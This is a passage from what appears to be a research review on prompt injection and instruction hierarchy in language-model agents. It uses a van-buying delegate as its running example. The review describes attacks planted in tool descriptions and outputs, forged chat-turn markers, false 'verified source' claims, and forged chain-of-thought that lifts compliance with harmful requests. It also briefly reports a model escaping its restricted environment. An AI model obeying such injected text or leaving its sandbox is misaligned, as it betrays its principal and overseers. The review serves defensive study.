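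*SecOPD* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection and tests it on SEP, points out that searching for the answer word can also wrongly count a response as obedience. The word may occur inside a longer word, or the model may quote the stray instruction without following it. The method can therefore understate how well a model separates instructions from data, so *SecOPD* adds a language model as a judge to catch such cases.

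The test resembles a live chat in which the van seller's lines arrive as user messages. But SEP gives credit for ignoring every instruction in the data, so a delegate with a perfect score might leave the seller's question about viewing times unanswered. SEP is therefore more useful for comparing defences, or changes to a model's architecture, than for deciding whether a delegate serves its principal well.

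### The same line in a user's message and in a tool's text

A delegate also reads tool descriptions, which explain what each tool does and when to use it. Outside companies often write them, and a delegate can load them through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. The site where the van seller advertises might provide a tool for making offers and include a line in the tool's description telling the assistant to offer the full asking price.

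*Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 98 cases. Each case had a harmful instruction, such as redirecting an email to another address, and an invented reason for it. The wording was identical, character for character, whether it appeared in the user's message or in the tool's text. The tool's text was a description in 50 cases and an output in 24. In the remaining 24, the description of one tool contained an instruction about using another. An attack counted as a success when the model called a legitimate tool with the attacker's details. Without the harmful instruction, no model did this.

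Directly comparing instructions in the user's message with instructions in a tool's text would mislead, because a model that reads tool descriptions also has tools to call. Syed and Yasaei therefore added a control in which the instruction was in the user's message but the model had the same tools, and they scored it in the same way. When the instruction was in the user's message, Qwen3 Next 80B followed it in 16.0 per cent of cases without tools and 83.7 per cent with them. When it was in the tool's text, the model followed it in 41.5 per cent. Without the control, the model would seem to follow a tool's instructions more often than its user's, but it follows them about half as often when it has the same tools in both conditions.

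Five of the models were agent-oriented, meaning that their developers advertise tool use as a main aim of post-training. The other five were general models. The researchers' counts give these success rates, with the same tools available throughout:

| Cases | Models | Line in the user's message | Same line in the tool's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 written for a tool's description | Agent-oriented | 60.4% | 53.3% |
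| 50 written for a tool's description | General | 90.1% | 46.0% |
| 24 written for a tool's output | Agent-oriented | 26.1% | 6.7% |
| 24 written for a tool's output | General | 43.3% | 16.7% |

Syed and Yasaei report rates of 53.3 per cent for instructions in descriptions and 6.7 per cent for those in outputs, with nine of the ten models leaning the same way. They conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data. They call the instruction the same in both places, but the two figures come from different sets of cases, and the output cases were followed less often wherever they appeared. A fairer test compares each set with its own rate in the user's message. Agent-oriented models followed instructions in descriptions about 88 per cent as often as they followed them from the user, and instructions in outputs about 26 per cent as often, so the conclusion holds up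 well for them. For general models the figures are 51 and 38 per cent, a much smaller contrast. Measured in percentage points, the contrast reverses for general models, whose rate fell from its level in the user's message by 44.0 points for descriptions and 26.7 for outputs.

The output cases are the most relevant to the van purchase. In a typical one, the user wants a summary of an email that contains an order to send data to an outside address. The email either comes back from a tool or is quoted in the user's message. Across all ten models, the attack succeeded in 34.7 per cent of runs when the text was in the user's message and 11.7 per cent when it was in a tool output, and every model was more resistant to the tool output. Yet OpenAI's published rules give a quotation no more authority than a tool output. If her delegate behaves the same way, the buyer would take a greater risk by pasting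 the seller's email into the chat than by letting the delegate open it.

Models followed the harmful lines more often when they were in the user's message than when they were in the system message. The rates were 52.5 and 49.7 per cent respectively for agent-oriented models, and 77.7 and 56.5 per cent for general models. The experiments included no other system message that could conflict with these lines, so a user's request to redirect the user's own email may have seemed more reasonable than an operator's.

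The success rates depend heavily on the cases. Syed and Yasaei also ran the ten models on 379 cases from MCPTox, a benchmark that uses descriptions of real tools. Success rates there were 1.8 to 20.8 per cent, compared with 16 to 73 per cent on their own description cases. The two rankings of the models were similar but far from identical, with a correlation of 0.62.

### Position, role and label

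A system message has a different role from an email, but it also comes first and usually reads like a policy. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied these features separately. They used 1,080 short scenarios, written by AI agents and reviewed by the researchers, in which a model receives a task and up to five conflicting instructions. The instructions deliberately conflict over arbitrary choices, such as whether to put temporary files in folder A or folder B, so that none is more sensible than another.

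The instructions come from five sources: the operator's policy, a project's configuration file, the user, a tool result, and a note that the model supposedly saved in an earlier session. The operator's policy and the configuration file share the system message, and the saved note arrives as a user message under its own label. The team tested 14 open-weight models from three families in 26 configurations, running the Qwen models with and without reasoning and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models with reasoning only. A program scored all 1,887,356 replies by what the model did. Unless stated otherwise, the percentages exclude replies that followed none of the instructions.

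The effect of order depended on whether the user's line and the saved note were in the same message. When they were, the models followed whichever came first 72 to 95 per cent of the time. When they were in separate messages, the models followed the earlier one only 23 to 63 per cent of the time. The Qwen models usually followed the later message, especially when it came after the task. Qwen 3 followed the later line in 74 to 96 per cent of conflicts if it came after the task, and in 54 to 75 per cent if both lines came before it. Laddha and colleagues suggest that models may read a line after the task as a correction to it. The van seller's email always reaches the delegate after the buyer's request, which is where a competing line did best.

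| How often this line won | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The later line, among user, tool and saved note | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
| The line in the system message, against a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| The user's line, against the tool's line | 53–73% | 60–79% | 69–77% |

A line in the system message lost most of its conflicts in every Qwen configuration, although under the usual ranking it should always win. It won most of them only in gpt-oss, where it was placed in the developer message. This is probably partly because OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank developer messages above user messages, but the two model families differ in other ways too. If replies in which gpt-oss did nothing count against it, its success rate falls to 51 per cent for the larger model and 35 per cent for the smaller one.

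To isolate the effect of the role, the team sent the same line as a real system message and as a user message, both under the heading "Operator policy for this deployment." When the line came first and the task was to call a tool or write a file, it won less often as a real system message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points. This drop may come from the placement of the tool definitions rather than from the system role itself. The chat templates of all three families put those definitions in the system turn, so a real system line sits beside them, while its copy in a user message comes after them. Tasks about the format of a reply, which need no tools, showed no such drop.

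The role did help in other conditions. When the operator's line came last, gpt-oss followed it in about 88 per cent of conflicts if it was sent as a developer message, and in 54 to 63 per cent if it was sent as a user message with the same heading. The position and wording were the same in both cases, so the role accounts for most of the difference.

Moving rules between the system message and the user message can change a model's behaviour even when nothing contradicts them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports an experiment that placed the same long block of rules in one message or the other. With the rules in the user message, Claude Haiku followed 6.6 percentage points more of them, while Gemini Flash followed 8.7 points fewer. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no measurable difference. Neither placement was better for all five models tested.

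A user's line beat a tool's line more consistently. Laddha and colleagues measured the share of conflicts that the user's line won, counting both orders equally so that position cancels out. The share ranged from 52.6 to 78.5 per cent and was clearly above half in 20 of the 26 configurations. A model that always ranked users above tools would score 100 per cent. The tool in these trials read configuration settings, which people often want a model to respect, so the figures may overstate how much authority a model would give an email from a stranger.

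Most of the instructions were single lines, so they were clearer than instructions in real deployments. For 50 scenarios, the team embedded them in realistic text, such as an operator's prompt of about 200 words. The gpt-oss models followed the developer's line less often in this setting, by 15 points for the larger model and 30 for the smaller. The Qwen models showed changes in both directions.

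Stating the ranking explicitly helped some models. In another test, each line carried a priority number, and the system message stated that lower numbers take precedence. Qwen3.5-122B followed this rule in 75.7 per cent of conflicts without reasoning and 95.4 per cent with it. But no model followed the rule in 95 per cent of all its usable replies, even with only two priorities. The models also rarely mentioned the conflict. A search for typical phrases found a warning or a hedge in at most 2.9 per cent of replies to two-way conflicts. A delegate that behaved like this might pay the seller's price without telling the buyer that it conflicted with her limit.

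### Instructions that get through from a tool

McCauley and colleagues tested 19 closed and 13 open-weight configurations on the IH-BENCHMARK scenarios described earlier. When a tool output contradicted the user, closed models followed the user's requirements in an average of 79.3 per cent of cases, compared with 55.5 per cent for open models. Individual scores varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 per cent and GPT 5.4 scored 97.2 per cent, while Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4 per cent. Yet in Syed and Yasaei's experiment, a Qwen model of the same name followed only 8 of the 72 harmful instructions in tool outputs, so a model's resistance to such instructions in one set of cases is a poor guide to its resistance in another.

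The benchmark holds wording fixed less strictly than the other studies. Its scenarios for conflicts between the system message and the user differ from those for conflicts between the user and a tool, so the 15-point gap in average compliance isn't a clean measure of the channel's effect. The benchmark is mainly useful for showing which competing instructions models follow. Its 1,824 tool scenarios give the model an ordinary task, such as summarising emails or answering a support ticket, and place a competing instruction in the material that a tool returns. In control scenarios without that instruction, the models succeeded 98.3 per cent of the time on average.

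Models resisted some requests much better than others. They kept to the user's requirements in 80.3 per cent of cases where the line asked them to disclose information, 77.7 per cent where it asked for an action the user hadn't authorised, and 76.7 per cent where it asked for a permitted action with the wrong details. The van seller's note belongs in this last group, since the delegate may pay for a van but may not pay 9,800. Models kept to the requirements in only 49.8 per cent of cases where the line asked for a change in the form of the answer, such as a different language or an added sentence. One model, GLM 5, resisted 91.8 per cent of unauthorised actions but only 38.0 per cent of changes in format.

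A model that ignored tool outputs because of their source should ignore a harmless request about language as readily as a request to leak a file. McCauley and colleagues note that most of their requests were harmless in themselves, but they can't rule out that some of the actions overlap with behaviour that providers have specifically trained models to avoid. If so, a model could pass a test that uses only harmful requests by recognising the danger rather than the source. A counterparty's requests often look harmless, as when a seller asks the delegate to reply by tonight or to leave the worn tyres out of its report to the buyer.

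On average, models kept to the user's requirements in 63.4 per cent of cases when the system message had no warning about tool outputs, 69.3 per cent when it briefly stated that tool outputs are untrusted, and 76.2 per cent when it gave a detailed warning about injection. The benefit varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0 to 88.9 per cent, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite rose only from 31.6 to 35.2 per cent.

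Compliance also depended on how the line was set into the tool's text. Average compliance was 75.4 per cent when the line followed the legitimate content, and 69.6 per cent when formatting made it look as if that content had ended. It fell to 64.0 per cent when the line also asked the model to pause its task and do something else, perhaps because an explicit request to switch tasks made the attack easier to spot. Grok 4.20's compliance instead rose from 50.6 per cent on the plainest version to 77.2 per cent on the most insistent one.

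A model that refused to work would also pass many of these scenarios, so McCauley and colleagues checked whether the model had done the user's task in 10,000 passes. It had fully completed the task in 79.0 per cent of them and substantially completed it in another 16.8 per cent. The model therefore usually resisted without abandoning the user's task, at least when the user made only one request.

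### The reason for the difference between channels

Together, these experiments show that how often a model follows an instruction depends on the instruction's role, its position, and what it asks for. Models follow an instruction more often when it appears in the user's role than in a tool's, but the role alone doesn't determine whether they follow it. The experiments can't show why, because a model that mistakes an email for the user's words could follow it as often as one that knows who wrote it but gives way anyway.

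Laddha and colleagues gave models each instruction without a conflicting one and found that they followed it more often when it came from the user than when it came from a tool. The difference was up to 25.4 points and was clearly above zero in 23 of the 26 configurations. Some of the user's advantage in a conflict may therefore come from models being less likely to act on tool results at all, rather than from comparing the two sources.

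Syed and Yasaei used the 50 description cases to look for an explanation inside two of their models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B. They first trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations, to distinguish prompts with a harmful instruction from prompts with a harmless one of the same length. On Llama, probes trained and tested on the same channel were right at least 87 per cent of the time. At the deepest layer tested, a probe trained on user messages did no better than guessing on tool descriptions, and one trained on tool descriptions was right only 55 per cent of the time on user messages. What the probes learned was therefore largely specific to the channel.

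The researchers then used activation patching, which tests whether an internal state influences the output. They ran a model on the harmful and the harmless prompt, copied the last token's activations at a single layer from one run into the other, and measured how far the prediction moved towards that of the source run. On Llama, copying at layers 48 and 64 of 80 moved the predictions in both directions, while copying at layer 32 had no clear effect. The shifts were modest. In 44 of the 50 cases, the harmful and harmless prompts led to the same first token. In the other six, copying the harmful state into the harmless prompt changed the token five times, and copying the harmless state into the harmful prompt restored the harmless token every time. On GPT-OSS, the effect grew steadily with depth, from 8 per cent of the full difference at the first layer to all of it at the last.

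Syed and Yasaei infer that the models represent harmful instructions in a non-linear form that simple probes miss. Their evidence is weak, since the probes did well within each channel, and copying the last layer's state is bound to reproduce the output. The patching also changed the instruction from harmful to harmless but kept its channel the same, so it shows roughly where in the network an instruction takes effect but not how the model represents who wrote it. Syed and Yasaei didn't run the patching on tool outputs, so their results don't explain why models follow descriptions more readily than outputs.

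The channel also affects a model's written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) placed identically worded signs of a user's preference, such as a political leaning, in either the user's message or a tool's output. They tested 15 open-weight models and kept the cases in which a model took no firm position without the cue. The answers followed the preference at broadly similar rates in every condition, between 43 and 58 per cent. But all 15 models were less likely to write that they were adapting the answer when the cue came from a tool, by a gap that ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1 32B.

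On seven models, an instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed a related gap in how often they followed the preference without saying so. In some of them, the gap narrowed partly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message. The cues were preferences, not orders, and another model judged what the models had disclosed in their reasoning, so the result may not carry over exactly to injected instructions. If it does, someone reading a delegate's reasoning after a bad purchase would find fewer traces of the seller's email than of the buyer's own messages, even if both shaped the decision.

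## Experiments that change what a text claims or how it sounds

The counterfeit line in the van seller's email arrives through the same channel as the rest of his reply, and only its wording suggests that the buyer wrote it. Researchers have tested such cues by keeping a text in the same place in the input and changing its form or what it claims about its source.

### Rank, expertise and majority opinion

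In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) first measured how much a message's role, system or user, affects which rule a model follows, as a baseline for comparing claims of authority. They took 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and six pairs of incompatible rules, such as "at least ten sentences" and "fewer than five". They put one rule in the system message, and the task and the other rule in the user's message. They tested each pair both ways round, which made 1,200 cases. They also wrote longer, more realistic versions, and versions in which the system message insisted on its rule.

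The six models, all from 2024, obeyed a rule in 74.8 to 90.8 per cent of cases when it was the only one given. When the rules conflicted, the average share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 9.6 per cent for Qwen-7B to 45.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Stressing the system message's rule raised this share for all six models on the short prompts, but the best result was only 63.8 per cent, for GPT-4o.

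For three of the models, Geng and colleagues then put both rules in a single user message and attributed each rule to a source with a different level of authority. The sources were either a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or 90 per cent of surveyed experts and a minority. They varied the order of the rules and which rule had the stronger backing. The table shows how often the models followed the rule with the stronger backing, among replies that satisfied exactly one rule.

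| Model | System message over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every social claim scored higher than the system role. Geng and colleagues suggest that models absorb social hierarchies in pretraining, from text about bosses and experts, and learn the system role only later. But a model that ignored the attributions would score about 50 per cent, because each rule had the stronger backing half the time. Against that baseline, the CEO's name made little difference to Qwen-7B, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern more often than the CEO. Only majority opinion made all three models favour the rule with the stronger backing. The system role's low scores may also partly reflect position,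 since the user's rule came later and next to the task.

Newer models vary more in which text they favour. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports on eight models, some of which favoured the system message, some the user, and some neither. In the Gemma 4 family, the system message had more influence on larger models. But the tests by Laddha and colleagues showed that the system role still doesn't guarantee priority.

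### A wrong answer from a "verified source"

A claim of authority can also support a statement of fact. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), three small models answered medical questions that came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The models deferred to the hint more when its supposed source had more expertise.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested eight larger and newer models on trivia questions. Each question came with two possible answers, and the model had to reply in a short sentence. In one condition, a note before the question attributed the wrong answer to "the verified source". With the note, seven of the models switched to the wrong answer on between 44.7 per cent (GPT-5.4) and 87.5 per cent (Grok 4.20) of the questions they had answered correctly without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro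 switched on only 0.6 per cent.

In all five open-weight models, a hedged note that "one source" suggested the answer had the least effect, and a note calling the source "verified" had the most, though nothing in the prompt showed that anyone had verified it. When asked which century Louis IV and Louis V were kings of France in, Qwen3.5 correctly answered the tenth under every weaker wording and switched to the eleventh only when the note called the source "verified".

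Kumar and Chopra also had the user claim to be an expert and give the same wrong answer. The source's note raised GPT-5.4's rate of wrong answers by 34.5 points, while the user's claim lowered it by 3.1. For Grok 4.20, the note raised the rate by 79.6 points and the user's claim raised it by 0.8. Developers now train models against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever a user asserts. Kumar and Chopra argue that this training doesn't stop a model from deferring to a source.

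The two cues also differed in wording and position. The source's note was a flat statement before the question, while the user was only "pretty sure" and spoke after it. In a follow-up on three open-weight models, the researchers named the speaker and then quoted the same sentence in both conditions. This reduced the gap between source and user from 34.8 to 20.1 points for Qwen3.5 and from 86.5 to 50.0 for GPT-OSS-20B, so the wording accounted for part of the gap, but a large part remained.

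The researchers also used the same three models' activations to calculate one direction associated with a source's endorsement and another with a user's. Removing the source direction cut agreement with the wrong source by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user direction cut it by at most 11. The two directions were nearly parallel, so both probably capture mostly the presence of an endorsement, but the small difference between them had a large effect on behaviour.

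The effect also depended on where the endorsement appeared. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-OSS-20B answered wrongly 98.4 per cent of the time when the endorsement was in a note beside the question, 75.3 per cent when it was in the system message and 70.3 per cent when it was in a retrieved document. For Qwen3.5, the figures were 84.9, 26.8 and 41.0 per cent. The seller's email is most like a retrieved document, so the headline rates probably overstate the effect his claims could have.

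These notes contain no instructions, so a model could ignore every embedded instruction and still accept them. Kumar and Chopra point out that an agent might refuse a document's request to abandon its task yet believe the document's false account of that task. The seller's story that the buyer agreed to 9,800 by telephone would work this way.

### When the model has nothing else to go on

The models in the trivia experiments could answer correctly from memory, but a delegate usually can't tell from memory whether the buyer has raised her limit. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested a situation more like the delegate's. Claude Opus 5 had to report the colour code of an invented item, or abstain if the context didn't give it enough basis for an answer. Bronder planted a wrong code and varied how it reached the model.

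In the first run, the model adopted the code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool result contained it, and in none of 22 when an earlier assistant message did. A repeat four days later gave 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. The difference, which looked like special trust in tool results, largely disappeared in a third study, in which the user announced two records and told the model to inspect both. The model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when it came in a tool result and in 60 of 60 when it came as plain text. The tool format therefore wasn't necessary for the model to adopt the code, though doing so was hardly an error in that study, since the user had told the model to look there.

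A warning label didn't clearly help. In one condition of the first run, Bronder wrapped the tool result in extra fields, one of which marked its contents as unchecked. The model still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. When the planted code was correct, it used the labelled record in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the wrapping. The label therefore seems to have kept the model from using some good information without protecting it from bad information, but the samples are small and come from one model on one task.

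### Changing only a source marker

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, ran a more tightly controlled experiment. They built 450 tasks in which an agent must choose its next tool and fill in the tool's arguments. The prompt contained the user's goal, trusted records that settled the answer, and a policy explaining which sources could decide it. The researchers then added one more statement, keeping its text and position the same while changing the marker in front of it from a trusted current record to an untrusted external one.

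Changing the marker on an added statement changed 1.7 per cent of the choices made by five open-weight models when the statement supported the right answer, and 5.4 per cent when it competed with the right answer. Marking a competing statement as untrusted corrected 4.0 per cent of the choices and turned 1.2 per cent from right to wrong.

| Added statement | Wrong choices, five models | Wrong choices, Llama 3.3 70B |
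|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Competing, marked untrusted | 9.5% | 7.4% |
| Competing, marked trusted | 12.2% | 14.7% |

The models therefore took some account of the marker, but statements marked untrusted still led to extra mistakes. The policy also reduced the rate of wrong choices after such statements, from 14.9 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Nearly all of this reduction came from two of the five models, Mistral Small and Llama. DeepSeek-V2-Lite did no better with the policy than without it.

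These effects are much smaller than those of the "verified source", probably because Liao and colleagues' prompts contained the right answer from an authorised source. Removing some of that evidence revealed more dependence on the rest. In one task, the user authorised two bags on a flight, but an old saved preference called for four. Qwen3-4B chose two. It chose four when the researchers deleted the user's authorisation, and two again when they also deleted the old preference. This pattern appeared in 2.4 per cent of comparisons. The researchers designed the tasks to contain conflicts, so none of these rates estimates how often agents go wrong in practice.

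The same thing could happen to the van buyer's delegate. As long as her limit of 9,000 is in its context, the delegate can weigh the seller's line against it. But if the software has shortened a long conversation and dropped her message, his line may be the only statement about price left.

### Text in the form of chat turns

A text can also imitate the format of the conversation. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2026) placed attackers' instructions in tool outputs, either as plain text or formatted as chat turns with the target model's own role markers. They used InjecAgent and AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as banking and booking travel while attackers' text appears in tool outputs.

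The content also came in two versions, a single instruction and a staged conversation. The conversation opened by presenting the attacker's request as an extra one from the user, and then a fictitious user and assistant agreed on it. The table shows attack success rates averaged over six open-weight models.

| Content | Benchmark | Plain text | Form of chat turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single instruction | InjecAgent | 15.1% | 45.9% |
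| Single instruction | AgentDojo | 5.2% | 32.1% |
| Staged conversation | InjecAgent | 7.7% | 52.3% |
| Staged conversation | AgentDojo | 20.0% | 39.0% |

The chat form raised the average in every row, but the increase varied by model. For single instructions on InjecAgent, the attack success rate rose from 0 to 57.3 per cent on GLM-4.5 but only from 16.5 to 17.7 on Grok-2. Chang and colleagues attribute Grok-2's small change to the weak role markers in its chat template. When they tried other models' templates, attacks generally succeeded more often the more closely the template resembled the target's own.

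Replacing the letters in the markers with look-alike characters from other alphabets brought success back down to roughly the plain-text level. A person would read both versions the same way, so the models were responding to the tokens, not their appearance. Because the team reached the models through a hosted service, its results, unlike those of Zhan and colleagues, don't separate the effect of real special tokens from that of typed imitations.

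The imitation also interfered with the users' tasks. On AgentDojo, Qwen-3 completed 50.9 per cent of them when the injected instruction was in plain text and 28.3 per cent when the same instruction was in chat form. In tests on Qwen-3 and Grok-3, the chat form succeeded more often than a plain-text attack with no defence, even when the researchers repeated the user's request or put delimiters around the tool output. Two detection programs lowered the attacks' success rates, but they discarded the whole tool output whenever they raised an alarm, so the agents often couldn't finish the job.

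### A counterparty who claims to speak for the principal

Of these experiments, the staged conversation in plain text comes closest to reproducing the van seller's trick, because it falsely attributes a request to the user without borrowing any markers. Compared with a single instruction, it halved the attack's success rate on InjecAgent and nearly quadrupled it on AgentDojo. The staged conversation was also longer and more persuasive, so the false attribution may not explain either change. In the email experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a false claim of authority added only about four percentage points to a failure rate already near 50 per cent.

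Models can also reject a plain claim of identity. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five chat models that the person typing was one of their developers, and none accepted this. When then asked to devise a test that would settle the matter, Claude declined because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT wrote questions but maintained that good answers would show knowledge and not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote questions, received detailed answers based on public information, and accepted the person as a developer.

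Accepting the identity changed little else. Qwen and Mistral said it brought no new privileges, and Llama still refused to reveal server names or passwords. The study covers only a few staged conversations, but it shows how a model can correctly reject a claim and then accept it because a text sounds as though the claim were true.

The results suggest that merely claiming a message comes from the principal has a small and inconsistent effect. Counterparties have more success when their text takes the form of the principal's turn, or when it presents a convenient fact as already checked. The van seller, for example, could remark that the new limit is confirmed, and a delegate might take this as news about its instructions without weighing it as a request.

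### When content is good evidence of who wrote a text

One could argue that models are right to use such cues. People judge writers by content, and a clerk may spot a forged letter because it doesn't sound like the manager. A delegate that gave no weight to what a text says about itself would also miss a lot of information. Kumar and Chopra don't want agents to ignore outside information, since a reliable source may correct an error. They haven't tested whether their models still benefit from correct sources after the source direction is removed.

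How much a cue is worth depends on who else could have produced it. In the language of probability,

odds that the principal wrote it, given the cue = odds before seeing the cue × P(cue | principal) / P(cue | someone else)

In ordinary chat transcripts, people rarely imitate each other, so the last fraction is large and a model can safely go by how a text sounds. In a seller's email, the starting odds are low because the buyer has her own channel to the delegate, and the last fraction is smaller because the seller can easily copy her tone. Suppose that, among a thousand sellers' emails, one passes on a real message from the buyer and ten contain equally convincing counterfeits. A line that sounds like her is then genuine one time in eleven. Without the counterfeits, the same line would nearly always be genuine.

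So the reply holds when imitation is difficult or pointless. Liao and colleagues' marker was useful because the people who built the prompt wrote it, and it would mean nothing if the seller could type it himself. The developer test failed because anyone could look up plausible answers and the models couldn't check them. Cues that count against a writer are safer to use, since a seller has no reason to fake the signs of a scam. A delegate can therefore trust a text less because of a suspicious phrase, even if no phrase can make it trust the text more.

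The reply is also stronger where the principal has left something open. If the buyer hasn't said how to arrange a viewing, the delegate can reasonably follow the seller's suggestion, but a cue shouldn't reverse a decision she has made. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI reported, in which a model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. A public code repository asked contributors to submit their work there, and the model found a way out of its restricted environment and did so. A contributor with no other instructions could sensibly have followed the repository's request.

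When a mistake would be serious, the delegate can look for evidence that the counterparty couldn't have written. In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a tool that checked the code against a reliable source. The model used it in all 144 conversations and gave the correct answer every time. The van buyer's delegate can similarly ask her whether the limit has changed.

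## Measurements inside the model: which role it assigns to a text

If the buyer's delegate pays 9,800, we can't tell from the payment whether it mistook the seller's line for the buyer's or knew it was the seller's and paid anyway. In an open-weight model, researchers can look for the answer in the activations, the vectors that the model computes for each token while producing a reply. Ye and colleagues devised the role probe, which most of this work uses, and their argument that prompt injection is role confusion depends on its results.

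### Training a probe on text without a speaker

A role probe is a classifier that takes the activations at one token and returns a probability for each role. If it is trained on ordinary conversations, with the role markers as labels, its scores are ambiguous. Tone and marker nearly always agree in those conversations, so a high score for the user role could mean either that the token sits between user markers or that the text is worded like a request.

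Ye and colleagues avoided this by using text that belongs to no role. For each model, they took 250 passages of web text of up to 1,024 tokens each and put a copy of every passage between each role's markers. Because the words were identical, only the markers could make the copies' activations differ. Where a chat template placed a passage later in one role than in others, they added random filler to the other copies so that the positions matched. They left out the markers' own activations.

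The probe computes

P(role *r*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ)

where *h* is the activation vector at a token, *w*ᵣ and *b*ᵣ are the weights learned for role *r*, and the sum runs over all the roles. Each *w*ᵣ is a direction, and a token generally scores higher for a role the further its activations lie along that role's direction. Ye and colleagues call the score for the user role Userness, and speak in the same way of Toolness and Systemness. Their name for the reasoning score is CoTness, after "chain of thought". They accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, which had played no part in its training.

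### A conversation about tomatoes

Ye and colleagues began with gpt-oss-20b and a short chat in which a beginner asks how to grow tomatoes and then where to plant them in Austin. The model reasons and answers twice. They gave the model this chat with the correct markers, with no markers, and with the whole chat inside one pair of user markers. The table shows the average score each kind of text received for its original role.

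| Markers | Reasoning | User's messages | Assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| User markers around everything | 85% | 82% | 92% |

The markers made almost no difference. In the last version, they labelled the reasoning as user text, yet it scored 2 per cent as user text. The probe had learned only how markers affect the activations, but it responded to tone here. Ye and colleagues conclude that tone and markers shift the activations in the same direction, and that tone shifts them more.

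They repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations. The users' messages came from two public collections, and each model wrote its own answers so that the assistant text would be in its own voice. They then put each whole conversation between tool markers, where the van seller's email would be.

| Model | Userness between user markers | Userness between tool markers | Toolness between tool markers |
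|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the markers had determined which role the model assigned, the users' messages would have scored close to 0 for Userness and 100 for Toolness in the last two columns. The assistant's answers were even less affected, still scoring 85 to 98 per cent as assistant text when placed between tool markers. The table shows readings from the middle of each network, but the pattern was much the same at other depths.

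The markers may still leave a trace of their own despite these figures. Tone never varied between the copies in the training set, so training didn't reward the probe for ignoring it. A probe trained on text whose tone and markers indicate different roles might find a direction that follows the markers. Syed and Yasaei also suspect that linear probes miss some of what patching detects.

The test text was also unusual, because a complete dialogue inside a tool output looks more like a transcript than like an email with one odd line. When Ye and colleagues hid a single command, with some forged reasoning, in each of 100 web pages, the command averaged 51.1 per cent Userness and 32.5 per cent Toolness. That is still a lot of confusion, but less than the table suggests.

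For system text, position seems to have the effect that tone has for other kinds of text. In gpt-oss-20b, unmarked text at the start of the input scored close to 100 per cent Systemness, while a genuine system message inserted at the hundredth token scored 5 per cent. Ye and colleagues also took 160 prompts from Geng and colleagues' material in which a system rule and a user rule conflict. They used the balance of Systemness and Userness to predict which rule would win, with an AUROC of 0.74. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case of one kind scores higher than one of the other kind, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Prompt length alone reached 0.59.

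### Forged reasoning

A model is supposed to act on its own reasoning without working everything out again, so an outsider gains a lot if the model mistakes their text for that reasoning. Forged reasoning is text that someone else writes in the style of the model's working notes and places in a user message or a tool output. Ye and colleagues had another language model write a forgery for each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test. Each forgery argued that its request was allowed, and they attached it to that request.

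On six OpenAI models from 2025, the bare requests and older kinds of attack succeeded 0 to 4 per cent of the time, while attacks with forged reasoning succeeded about 60 per cent of the time on average. With forged reasoning, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80 per cent of the time, and the three GPT-5 models between 17 and 52 per cent. In the web-page test described earlier, adding forged reasoning to the hidden command raised its success rate from near zero on most models to between 56 and 70 per cent on all of them.

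Forgeries can work by persuading the model or by passing for its own thoughts. To test which, Ye and colleagues wrote some with absurd reasons, such as the requester carrying a lucky coin. These succeeded 60 per cent of the time, and plausible ones 63 per cent. A model weighing a stranger's argument should have rejected the absurd ones. They then had the forgeries reworded in ordinary prose without changing the argument, and average success fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

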